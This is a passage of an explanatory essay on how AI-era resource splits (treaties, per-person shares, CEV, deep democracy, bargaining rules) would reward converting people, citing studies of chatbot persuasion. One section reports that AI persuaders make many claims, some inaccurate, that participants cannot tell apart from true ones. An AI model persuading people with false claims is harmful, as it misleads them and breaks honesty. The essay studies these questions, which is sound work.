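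AI could also help enforce the terms. Each country could install systems that would automatically retaliate in proportion to any violation, or that would damage the country itself if it cheated. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack, though with far finer control. Each side would have to check that the other's system did what its owner claimed, which might be as hard as finding hidden weapons.

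The countries could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems they had jointly designed. In the past, any world police force strong enough to do this job would have become the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that an AI enforcer could be tamper-proof and open to inspection. The countries could also merge some functions so that they depended on each other, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

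A more modest deal would have an expiry date. It might cover only the resources either side could use in the next 20 years, with new talks near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. An expiry date also helps a government that is unsure how its own values will change, or how far to trust the AI systems advising it. But whoever is stronger when the deal expires will get better terms, so both sides may start competing for that position years in advance. Fixing shares indefinitely avoids this problem but creates others when populations change, as it has in Lebanon and India.

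Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these measures would work, but is more hopeful than not. It advises signing early, when the gains are largest because nobody knows who will win. But signing early makes enforcement harder, because nobody will have tested the AI systems meant to hold the winner to its promise. Political leaders might reasonably refuse to stake their countries on those systems.

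### Compromise between ideologies

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik made an earlier case for compromise between factions with different moral goals. He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including wild animals' pain. The welfarists want to end that pain, even if that means destroying most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

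But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of organisms, and more about large animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some of every species, and add lifelike robots or simulations that felt no pain. If the ecologists considered this outcome 60 percent as good as victory, each side would be certain of getting 60 percent of the value of victory, instead of an expected 50 percent.

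Forethought's two countries gain because they dislike risk, whereas the ecologists and welfarists gain because they want different things from the same forests, much as Kosoy's Ann and Ben gained by giving up hobbies that mattered more to the other person. Even a faction that doesn't mind risk can benefit from such an exchange, but it has to cooperate with its rival, because splitting every forest in half would give each side only about 50.

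Tomasik thinks people can compromise without sympathising with the other side. He has serious reservations about colonising space, but he would let others do it because they care about it so much, and he hopes they would accept safeguards against suffering in return. He recommends that people who want to reduce suffering start by cooperating and stop for a time if others do not reciprocate. Such strategies do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he uses as his model.

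Tomasik expects each faction's share to follow its chance of winning if the two sides kept fighting. That chance depends roughly on its money, political support, cultural influence and technology, and on how much it could still grow. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering was small when he wrote, but he thought it might grow considerably, so he would not have settled early for minor concessions. He compared it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon rejected Google's $5.75 billion offer in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

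This gives a faction a reason to recruit before it signs, even if new members would not increase its share afterwards. Ten million more supporters might improve its chance of winning, and so increase the share it could demand. The same reasoning complicates Forethought's advice to sign early. If both sides agreed on how fast the faction was likely to grow, the odds would already reflect that growth, and waiting would not help the faction on average. But if the faction expects to grow faster than its rivals think it will, it will want to wait.

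Tomasik suggests that disagreement about the odds may be one reason people don't compromise more often. In Forethought's model, two countries can still reach a deal even when they disagree a lot. If each believed it had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would insist on at least 1,585 units, and the 10,000 available would easily cover both demands. If the two are equally optimistic, a deal becomes impossible only when each puts its own chance above about 92 percent, because their demands then add up to more than 10,000. But if they valued every unit equally, any overconfidence on both sides would prevent an agreement.

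Opponents often fail to compromise even when they would give up little. Tomasik cites a 2008 suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money that would otherwise cancel out and give it to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. Each side may think its own money is more effective, or donors may give partly to show which side they are on. Some people also hold sacred values, and offering them money to give one up makes them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to concede one sacred value in exchange for another, so such an offer might still persuade them.

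Some agents may prefer fighting to accepting a fixed share, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He imagines one that wants to build a single enormous happy brain and believes the brain's value rises with the square of its size. With half of all matter, it could build a brain worth a quarter of the maximum, but an even chance of getting all matter would have an expected value of half the maximum.

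### Equal weight or weight by power

Tomasik dislikes that bargains reflect the parties' power, but thinks there is "no way around it". Yudkowsky intended CEV partly to avoid this. He hoped that people who disagreed about almost everything could agree in advance to give every living person's extrapolated wishes equal weight.

In Arbital's example, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, but she needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They have no reason to prefer her wishes to Bob's unless hers are closer to their own. But they could all agree to count everyone. Arbital calls this a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. Counting all living people is a simple rule, and it includes everyone in the present political process. The dead and animals cannot obstruct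 the project if the AI leaves them out. Small children and isolated tribes cannot obstruct it either, but they will have to live in the resulting future, and ignoring them would be unkind.

*CEV*, a utilitarian critique, objects that this choice of minds is arbitrary and challenges the exclusion of animals, the dead, people who might have been born, and even minds that want only paperclips. Anyone who draws a line around some of these has already put their own values into the procedure. The objection has moral force, but it does less to weaken the practical argument, because people can coordinate on an arbitrary line if enough of them see it as the obvious one.

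A commenter on Arbital's page attacks the practical argument directly. The commenter, who also made the distinction in the first section between private wants and wants about the whole world, gives each of the characters a different proposal:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence.
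- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for everyone who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for future generations.

The commenter does not think any of these stands out enough to settle the argument. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight would drastically reduce the influence of almost all the researchers, investors and regulators involved in building the AI, and theirs is the cooperation the plan needs most.

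Yudkowsky's proposal already makes one concession to these people. Arbital describes a safeguard for the case where most of humanity, even on reflection, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would first work out what everyone wants. It would then work out what the project's contributors want, weighted by how much each had contributed, and let them accept or reject the first result without amending it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors would have a veto but no guaranteed share, so the safeguard would protect them from a result they find horrifying but would not preserve their earlier influence.

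A rough calculation using Forethought's model suggests that powerful parties would sometimes accept equal weight. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and China about 17 percent, so dividing the model's 10,000 units equally among people would give Americans about 400 and Chinese citizens about 1,700. At even odds, the race is worth only 100 units to each country. Both should therefore prefer equal division to racing, and the United States should do so until its chance of winning reaches about 65 percent.

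However, the two governments would have little reason to propose dividing resources equally among all people. An even split between themselves would give each 5,000 units and leave nothing for the other four-fifths of humanity, who have nothing to bargain with because they have no chance of winning the race. The calculation also assumes that governments count their citizens' shares as their own. Leaders who wanted to control the resources themselves would see equal division as a loss.

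The division that seems natural also depends on who is negotiating. Two evenly matched governments would probably think of half each, while a gathering of eight billion people might think of one share each. The United Nations is closer to the first case. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of population, and five states have permanent vetoes in the Security Council. But equal weight per person is easy to state, and outsiders could check fairly easily whether an AI's instructions follow it, whereas a complicated bargain gives every party some clause to renegotiate.

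The two kinds of share can also coexist. Forethought imagines the United States administering some stars as its citizens' property and giving each citizen an equal claim, or "star credit", that they can sell. A treaty could fix the boundary between American and Chinese stars while each government divided its own stars equally among its people. If a missionary converted a million Americans, the boundary would not move, but the converts could still spend their star credits on his church.

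## The case for one shared goal instead of a division

Treaties between powers and equal shares for persons both divide the future's resources among owners, who each decide what to do with their share. Some writers would instead have one process weigh everybody's values and produce a single plan for all the resources, as CEV does. Hubinger, who rejected equal shares, also wanted to leave part of the allocation to the AI's own judgement. A single plan might still give people private property, or even private utopias, but only if the process concluded that they wanted this.

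Yudkowsky considered an AI that gave each individual their own wish, and rejected it as a starting point. A collective process can later decide to give everyone a separate domain, but he thought separate domains could never redesign the rules that divided them. He called the move a "one-way hatch", because any mistake the programmers made about how the domains interact would be permanent. For example, an AI that served only what a six-month-old wants might never help it become an adult, because the idea that infants should grow up comes from their genes and parents, not from the infants themselves. He suspected that most people would want to be able to step in.

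The hatch offers a minority less than it seems to, because the majority has to agree to open it, and a majority that enjoys running other people's lives may refuse. A system of separate shares could also include a rule for amending itself, such as a vote of nine-tenths of the holders. Including that rule would mean conceding part of Yudkowsky's point, since the vote is a small collective process, but the holders would have no collective power over how people used their shares until they voted to amend the system.

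### How a small group could protect animals

Arbital argues that a single process could protect people who expect to be outvoted, and gives the example of an animal-rights activist. She shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to make it protect animals, because CEV takes account of how strongly people want things. Few people living alongside a superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

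Suppose five of the 100 people in the toy society are vegans, and each thinks animal farms make the world 30 points worse. The other 95 prefer real meat to an artificial copy, and would lose 1 point each if the farms closed. In a majority vote, the farms stay open by 95 to 5. If the society instead chooses the option with the highest total points, the farms close, because the vegans gain 150 points and the others lose only 95.

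Simple addition would reward anyone who exaggerated. Arbital refers to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has a limited amount of influence and can spend much of it on one decision. If everyone in the toy society had 100 points of influence for all decisions, the vegans could spend 40 each on closing the farms, or 200 in total. The others might spend 1 each on keeping them open. The vegans would win, but each would have only 60 points left for everything else, so anyone who only pretended to care would lose influence over other decisions.

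This budget of influence is itself a per-person share, but of bargaining power instead of land or computing power. In Arbital's example, a vegan spends a "share of Earth's destiny-determination" on animals. The share is also open, since a person who becomes vegan before the AI works out its plan can spend theirs on animals too.

Some vegans will resent having to use any of their influence to secure what they regard as a basic moral requirement. Arbital replies that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to vegans rather than to people who disagree, and that it is fair for those who want an outcome to use some of their influence on it. Giving the animals votes might not help, because their extrapolated wishes could be very strange and might even include ruling over other suffering animals.

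Yudkowsky also protected minorities by making it easier to stop something than to bring it about. He imagined an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This rule helps people who mainly fear what others will do to them, since they need the power to stop things more than the power to start them.

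But giving weight to strong feelings can also help people who want to interfere in others' lives. Kosoy's first round of bargaining ignores a neighbour's disgust at two men living together. CEV would count that disgust if it survived reflection, and a few disgusted people might outweigh many who were mildly tolerant. A faction could therefore gain influence by making its members more fervent as well as by recruiting new ones. Giving everyone the same fixed number of points to divide among issues would limit this, because a fanatic could put more weight on one issue only by putting less on others.

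### The "selfish bastards" problem

Strength of preference can't protect a minority if the majority also cares strongly. Arbital discusses such a case under the name "selfish bastards". Fred pays Grace to build a CEV-based AI, and Evelyn decides not to oppose them. It then turns out that 90 percent of humanity, even on reflection, would endorse a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that their wishes would outweigh even the intense objections of the other 10 percent, who include Evelyn, Fred and Grace.

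The three sponsors had good reasons to give everyone equal weight, but those reasons no longer apply. They wanted to be fair, but the plan is grossly unfair to the artificial people. They wanted to keep the project's supporters, but the 90 percent never supported it. They also wanted to defer to a process wiser than their own judgement, but this one is not wiser by their own standards.

The programmers could inspect the AI's plan before it acted and cancel the plan if they disliked it. But ancient Greeks who had built a CEV might have cancelled a good plan because they were horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a programming error that turned their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only yes or no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the plan. That person might sit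 in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. Yudkowsky had earlier called this person a Last Judge. He wanted someone tolerant, because he was sure that even a good future would contain something shocking to people today, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked Americans in 1800.

The staged check in the previous section gives the project's contributors a veto, replacing this judge with their own extrapolated wishes. Several of its details are meant to stop people from gaming it.

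If the contributors reject the first plan, the second leaves out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else. Arbital describes this as poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly object when the contributors unilaterally leave out those wishes.

The check works only if the contributors are better than the majority. If they too wanted to own slaves, they would approve the first plan. The second plan is also better at leaving out selfishness than zeal. A missionary who would force his faith on everyone to save their souls cares a great deal about other people's welfare, so the AI might keep his zeal. The check gives factions a new group to convert, because the contributors might number only a few thousand and can veto a plan based on the wishes of eight billion people. A faction that converted enough of them could block plans it hated,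 although it could not write one.

### Deep democracy

Tyler John makes a more political case for a shared goal in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is for people who will not align AI with their own values, whether because they lack the power, because they think it would be wrong, or because everyone who tried would join a destructive race. John thinks their next best option is a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", so that any change in what anybody wants, however eccentric, would make some difference to the result. Majority rule fails this test, since the 40 Greens could come to care twice as much about their cause without getting a single unit.

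Nobody would gain by building such an AI first, because it would follow the same process whoever built it. A bare majority could not take everything, and someone with very unusual values would still get a place for them in the future. In the comments on the post, John gave the example of someone who values matter arranged to produce pleasure 10²⁰ times as much as whatever it would otherwise become. If nobody arranges any matter this way, the future is almost worthless by that person's standards. With a thousandth of the resources, they could achieve a thousandth of what they hoped for, which is 10¹⁷ times better. John also counts it as an advantage that results would depend on how many people care about something, but this dependence also makes converts valuable.

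A commenter asked how this would work if 1 percent of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49 percent wanted to spread nature to other planets, and the rest cared about neither. John suggested spreading nature without sentient animals, or looking after the animals' welfare. If two groups wanted exactly opposite things, their wishes would partly cancel, so nature might spread slightly less.

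To find such compromises, John would maximise the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash bargaining. Another commenter had used this method to divide a budget between moral worldviews, and found the results very sensitive to the disagreement point. In the commenter's example, which has two options, one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the other only about what happens nearby.

| Disagreement point | Option | First worldview's gain | Second worldview's gain | Product |
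|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Present course | B | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | A | 10,002 | 12 | 120,024 |
| Worst possible outcome | B | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

B wins when the options are measured from the present course, but A wins when the same options are measured from the worst possible outcome. Random dictatorship is a particularly dangerous disagreement point, because a small group that wanted to harm everyone else could exploit it. The commenter's group had begun with a safer one, in which each worldview spent its own slice of the budget. The group then found no good compromises, because every worldview preferred its slice to any adjustment. Starting from separate shares may therefore leave the parties with those shares instead of a shared goal.

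### Redistribution followed by trade

Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow at Forethought who posts as finm, replied that the proposal was underspecified. He wrote that John's description was "close to being good by definition", and that any real system would have to make trade-offs. He also could not tell who should adopt it. Individuals, he argued, would rather have their AIs pursue their own aims. Companies sell many specialised models that mostly follow customers' instructions, and customers would drop a model that pursued a moral vision instead. An executive with total control of one all-powerful AI might face the choice John describes, but Moorhouse thought it would probably be better for that person to give up the power.

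He also thought that trade already directs resources toward what people want in a very fine-grained way. Its great weakness is that rich people's wants count for more, which governments could correct by redistributing wealth, perhaps a lot of it. Suppose half of the toy society's 100 units are wet land and half are dry, and each person owns half a unit of each. The 40 Greens want forests, and value wet land at 1 point a unit and dry land at 0.2. The 60 Blues want observatories, and value dry land at 1 point and wet land at 0.2. Before any trade, the Greens' land is worth 24 points to them and the Blues' is worth 36 to them. If the Greens swap their 20 dry units for 20 of the Blues' wet ones, the totals rise to 40 and 52 without anyone having to work out a common plan.

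Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, explain the theory behind this. Welfare economists call an allocation efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. They have proved that, under certain conditions, competitive trade can reach any efficient allocation from a suitable starting distribution. A government could therefore change what people start with and leave the rest to markets. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a central AI could replace prices, because people often cannot say what they want until they have to choose among real goods. They take a stronger view from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that information about what people want does not exist before they choose. This is a serious problem for a planning ministry but less serious for CEV, because an AI that could work out what someone would want after years of reflection could presumably also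 predict what she would buy.

The theorem assumes that deals have no side effects on people outside them, but a vegan suffers from farms she never does business with. Goldstein and Salib also do not recommend dividing space equally. They argue that collective ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, while very small holdings let individual owners hold up large projects. They prefer medium-sized properties, even if these go to whoever arrives first, with democratic governments taxing and redistributing afterwards.

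John strongly agreed with Moorhouse about trade, provided people start with roughly equal wealth, and he sometimes thinks of deep democracy as a highly redistributive free market. On that view, deep democracy comes close to giving each person an open share and letting them trade, so a missionary could still increase his cause's resources by converting shareholders.

### Whether reflection would cancel conversions

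CEV counts a missionary's conversions only if they survive reflection, a safeguard that a simple system of open shares lacks. The reference page *normative extrapolated volition*, on the moral theory behind CEV, distinguishes valid arguments, which alone should affect the extrapolation, from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain.

Let v be a person's values before she meets a missionary, c(v) her values afterwards, and R(v) the values she would reach from v by reflection. Converting her makes no difference to the AI if

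R(c(v)) = R(v)

Suppose the Greens convert 11 Blues. Three joined because of a false story that the Blue leaders were thieves, and would return to the Blues if they learned the truth. Another four would have become Greens anyway after enough thought, so the AI was already going to count them as Greens. For these seven, the two sides of the equation are equal. The last four would have grown into wiser Blues if nobody had approached them but will now grow into wiser Greens, so only their conversions change what the AI does.

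The rule weakens the incentive for honest persuasion as well as for lying, because nobody needs to make an argument now if the AI will consider it later. If everyone's reflection led to the same values, all campaigning would be pointless. Even a belief that this will happen can prevent conflict. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers building an AI who were unusually careful to avoid mistakes. Although only a quarter of the world is Muslim, the programmers could agree to include everyone, because they expected people who reflected for long enough to accept Islam. An atheist who expected the opposite could agree to the same procedure. At least one side is wrong, but while both are confident, neither has a reason to convert anybody. A faction that doubts that reflection will favour its values does have a reason to recruit.

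Several arguments support this doubt. Yudkowsky himself thought it quite unlikely that everyone would discover a single moral theory. He also allowed that different ways of setting up the extrapolation might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standards, but he did not mind much as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. Forethought argues that even if there are objective moral truths, many or most people might not act on them. Moorhouse similarly argues that good moral views will win if they are the most persuasive and somebody thinks of them, but that bad ones may spread better even among people with access to excellent reasoning.

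If reflection leads people to different conclusions, the filter changes which methods of conversion work. Lies would achieve little, and so would threats that produce only outward obedience. Raising children in a faith would achieve much more, because they may grow up with no false beliefs about ordinary facts for the AI to correct. Mormons who disapprove of polygamy today might still disapprove after learning every detail of how the US government pressed their church to abandon it.

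Conversion can also change how a person reflects. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, but a convert whose new faith treats doubt as a temptation might wish to be spared the arguments against that faith. Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond partly answers this problem. If Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty, his wishes are muddled and the AI should give them less weight. This answer doesn't cover a believer who would never regret having refused to listen, because that believer's wishes aren't muddled in this way.

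Factions also have a reason to convert undecided people. Yudkowsky's AI gives little weight to wishes it cannot predict, so a woman who is equally likely to end up a Green or a Blue adds little to either side. If a missionary made it 95 percent likely that she would end up a Green, she would add more to the Green side. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to model people as growing up together, because nobody develops their values in isolation. A faction that was already large when the AI began could then win over more people inside the extrapolation, unless the AI left that kind of influence out.

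The outcome also depends on when the AI records people's minds. The page on extrapolated volition imagines a pill that makes you want to kill people. Taking it would not make killing right, because what is right for you depends on the mind you have now. This protects people against pills they might take later. But if someone had slipped you the pill last year, the AI would start from the mind the pill produced, and reflection might not undo the damage. An earlier record would avoid last year's pill, but no available record predates all conversion. For example, a Mexican Catholic's reflection would begin from Catholicism, which reached her ancestors with the Spanish conquest.

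## What a convert is worth under each rule

Some conversions would survive reflection, and how much a faction gained from them would depend on how the AI divided resources. In the toy society of 40 Greens, 60 Blues and 100 units, f(n) is again the number of units the Green cause gets when n people are Green.

### Majority rule and the three kinds of share

Under majority rule, as before, 11 converts are together worth 100 units, and any beyond the eleventh only protect the majority against desertions.

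With open per-person shares, f(n) = n. Each convert adds one unit of resources, and the sixtieth is worth as much to the Greens as the first, so a faction that finds recruiting worthwhile has no reason to stop at a majority. Very small movements gain more from recruiting than they would under majority rule. A sect of three would need 48 converts to win a vote and may never get them, but with open shares its fourth member increases its resources by a third.

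Sealed shares reward conversion only until the AI records everyone's values. If it does so on 1 January, a Blue who joins the Greens on 31 December brings them a unit, but one who joins on 2 January brings nothing. Before the recording date, a convert is worth as much as under open shares, so factions would hurry to make converts.

Under faction shares, converts bring the cause no extra resources, because the Greens have 40 units however many members they have. But members may also want a personal benefit from the share, or a say in how the faction spends it. Ten converts would cut each Green's portion from 1 unit to 0.8, and expelling ten members would raise it to 1.33. Existing members therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out.

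A fixed share also makes the faction's leadership worth fighting for, because whoever decides what the Green cause requires directs 40 units. If the members decide by vote, majority rule applies again within the faction, and a wing with 19 supporters could gain control of all 40 units by persuading two more members. If 41 Blues signed up as Greens, they could outvote the original 40 and send the Green units to the Blue cause. The Blue faction would still have its own 60 units, but 20 Greens could then join it and outvote the 19 Blues who had stayed. A charter that fixed the Greens' aims would prevent such takeovers, but it would also stop sincere Greens from revising those aims if they changed their minds.

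### Bargaining over a common fund

Now suppose the AI holds all 100 units in a common fund. The two factions must bargain over how to divide it, and nobody gets anything if they fail to agree. Let x be the fraction that goes to the Green cause. Each Green values the result at x and each Blue at 1 − x.

Nash bargaining picks the x that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible:

x⁴⁰(1 − x)⁶⁰

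The logarithm of this product is 40 ln x + 60 ln(1 − x), which is largest when 40/x = 60/(1 − x). This gives x = 0.4, so the Greens get 40 units. With n Greens, the same steps give n units. Each convert is therefore worth one unit, as with open per-person shares, even though nobody owns a share.

*Funding Public Projects* (2020) recommends the Nash rule for dividing money among public projects partly because it treats groups in proportion to their size. This proportionality protects minorities, but it also lets a faction increase its share by recruiting. It arises only if the AI counts each person as a party to the bargain. If each faction sent a single negotiator, the Nash product would be x(1 − x), which is largest when each faction gets half, regardless of size.

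Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining gives both factions the same fraction of their best possible result. Each faction's best result is the whole fund, so each receives 50 units, even with one Green and 99 Blues. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) describes the same feature in a related egalitarian rule, which treats a group of people with identical wishes exactly like one person.

Ordinary converts are worth nothing under this rule, but new factions are worth a great deal. Suppose the Greens split into a party for oak forests and a party for pine forests, and each says it cares only about its own trees. Each of the three parties now gets a third of the fund, so forests get 67 units instead of 50. With g Green parties and b Blue ones, the Greens get g/(g + b) of the fund. The Blues would respond by splitting too. If this continued until every person was a separate party, the Greens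 would have 40 parties out of 100, and a convert would again be worth one unit. An official could refuse to recognise sham parties, but would then be deciding who got large parts of the fund.

The table shows what converts add to the Green cause when it starts with 40 members. The results for random dictatorship, in which the AI does what one randomly chosen person wants, are averages.

| Rule | Green units with n members | Gain from 1 convert | Gain from 11 converts | Gain from all 60 Blues |
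|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 up to 50 members, then 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Open per-person shares | n | 1 | 11 | 60 |
| Sealed shares, before the date | n | 1 | 11 | 60 |
| Sealed shares, after the date | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faction shares | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | n | 1 | 11 | 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining | 50, for 1 to 99 members | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Random dictatorship | n, on average | 1 | 11 | 60 |

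Under faction shares, and under sealed shares after their date, converts cannot bring a cause more resources because the split stays the same even if support becomes unanimous. The Green cause would still receive 40 units after the last Green had left it, and the Blue cause would still receive 60 in a society made up entirely of Greens.

### The cost of a convert

Whether a faction campaigns also depends on how many units it uses to win each convert. If each convert takes 3 units, the Greens need 33 units to win 11. Under majority rule, those 11 converts bring in 100 units, for a net gain of 67. With open per-person shares, the Greens would lose 2 units on every convert, so they would not try to convert the Blues.

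If each conversion takes 0.5 units, the Greens can spend 5.5 units to gain 100 under majority rule. With open shares, they net half a unit per convert, so they do best by converting all 60 Blues, spending 30 units for a net gain of 30. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining would also reward total conversion, because the Greens could spend 30 units to convert every Blue and collect the 50 units the Blues would otherwise receive.

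Under majority rule, a campaign is worthwhile if converting each person takes less than 100/11 units, or about 9. Under open shares, it is worthwhile only if each conversion takes less than 1 unit. Between 1 and about 9 units, open shares prevent campaigns that majority rule would encourage. Below 1 unit, open shares encourage a wider campaign than majority rule does, with 60 targets instead of 11.

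Some people are harder to convert than others, which would limit the campaign. If converting the first Blue takes 0.05 units, the second 0.10 and so on, the twentieth takes a full unit and the Greens have no reason to go further. If every conversion took half as many units, that limit would move to the fortieth Blue.

These figures assume that the Blues don't respond. Suppose instead that both sides campaign for every person, and that a side's chance of winning someone equals its share of the total effort spent on that person. If the Greens spend e units and the Blues d units on someone whose share is worth 1 unit, the Greens' expected gain is

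e/(e + d) − e

Each side does best to spend a quarter of a unit per person when the other does the same. With 100 people, the two sides together spend 50 units, half of everything the society has. Majority rule wastes the same amount if each side's chance of winning all 100 units equals its share of the total campaign effort, because each side then spends 25. In this model, open shares save the losing side from getting nothing but do not reduce the total the two sides spend. They would reduce it only if persuading anyone at all took more effort than one share is worth.

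### How much AI persuasion costs and how long it lasts

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the price of changing an American voter's mind. Their chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees state colleges charge residents. It raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, roughly as much as a video of a teacher making the same case. Running the chatbot cost about five cents a conversation, but getting people to talk to it cost much more, since $199.74 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations.

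They put the cost of each additional supporter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement would have only 1 percent of its experimental effect. The 12 specialists they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14 percent for advertisements. At 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per supporter, far less than the chatbot.

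Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots released in 2025 raised support for the same college policy by 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, against 5.9 for a human advertisement, although the researchers took the human figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

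AI systems are now also more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with groups that included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group. The AI's advantage over debaters who had studied its methods disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. That advantage had come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation instead of 12.

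Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information. Open shares have no filter like CEV's, so they would count every conversion that rested on false claims.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A faction that wanted to influence a single count of people's values would therefore save its campaign for the last few weeks before it. Someone who wanted to influence open shares for centuries would have to keep talking to people, or persuade them to commit their resources while they were still convinced.

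In a test by the same team, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the earlier gifts.

Persuading people to act may also require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation made people, on average, 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition,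 while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If an AI counted what people valued, factions would try to win over their opponents, but if it waited for people to assign their shares, factions might do better by urging lukewarm supporters to assign them now.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants were told it was meant to persuade them. Such a disclosure would make converts harder to win without changing what each one was worth.

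In all these experiments people changed their views on particular policies or causes, which is a much smaller change than adopting a new religion or moral theory. However, an equal share of the reachable universe might be two and a half galaxies. Even if a lasting conversion cost a thousand times the highest chatbot estimate, or $74,000, that would be a tiny fraction of the value of one share. But factions would have to pay in advance, out of what they own today. A movement with $1 billion could afford about 13,500 converts at that price, or about 13.5 million at the original estimate of $74, so its present budget would limit its campaign long before the value of a share did.

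### Rulers who shape opinion

Under majority rule, cheaper persuasion can also change how divided a society is. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the elite knows it may want a different policy later.

Without a rival, such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer. If 90 percent of people support today's policy and the elite later wants the opposite one, it has to change the minds of 40 percent of the population, whereas it would have to persuade almost nobody if opinion were evenly divided. Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion moves a society to an even split faster.

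A rival changes the calculation, because it can win over an evenly divided public just as easily. Suppose getting its policy is worth 1 to the rival, and moving a fraction d of the public costs 25d². The rival will pay to move up to 20 percent, since 25 × 0.2² = 1, so a majority of 70 percent is safe. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, the rival can afford to move 40 percent, and a majority must reach 90 percent to be safe. If the cost falls below 4d², even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, rival elites build large majorities when persuasion is expensive but push society towards an even split when it is cheap.

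The model assumes that elites shape the opinions of a passive public, and no data establish how large its costs would be. It applies best to an AI that repeatedly asks for majority approval. Open per-person shares would remove the appeal of an even split, because there is no threshold to reach and each convert is worth one unit however opinion is divided.

### Honest answers and changed values

A rule can reward conversion even if it gives people no reason to lie. Under random dictatorship, a person's answer matters only if the AI draws her name, and then she gets what she asked for. Lying could only harm her, so the rule is strategyproof. But each new Green raises the chance of a Green dictator by one percentage point, which is worth one unit on average. Majority rule between the Green and Blue plans is also strategyproof, since no Green can help her cause by voting Blue, but under it 11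 converts gain the Greens 100 units.

Strategyproofness protects the AI from false reports of people's current values. But a genuine convert's report is true, and the AI can't distinguish her from someone who has been Green since childhood. Any rule that gives the Greens more when more people are sincerely Green must therefore reward conversion in at least some cases.

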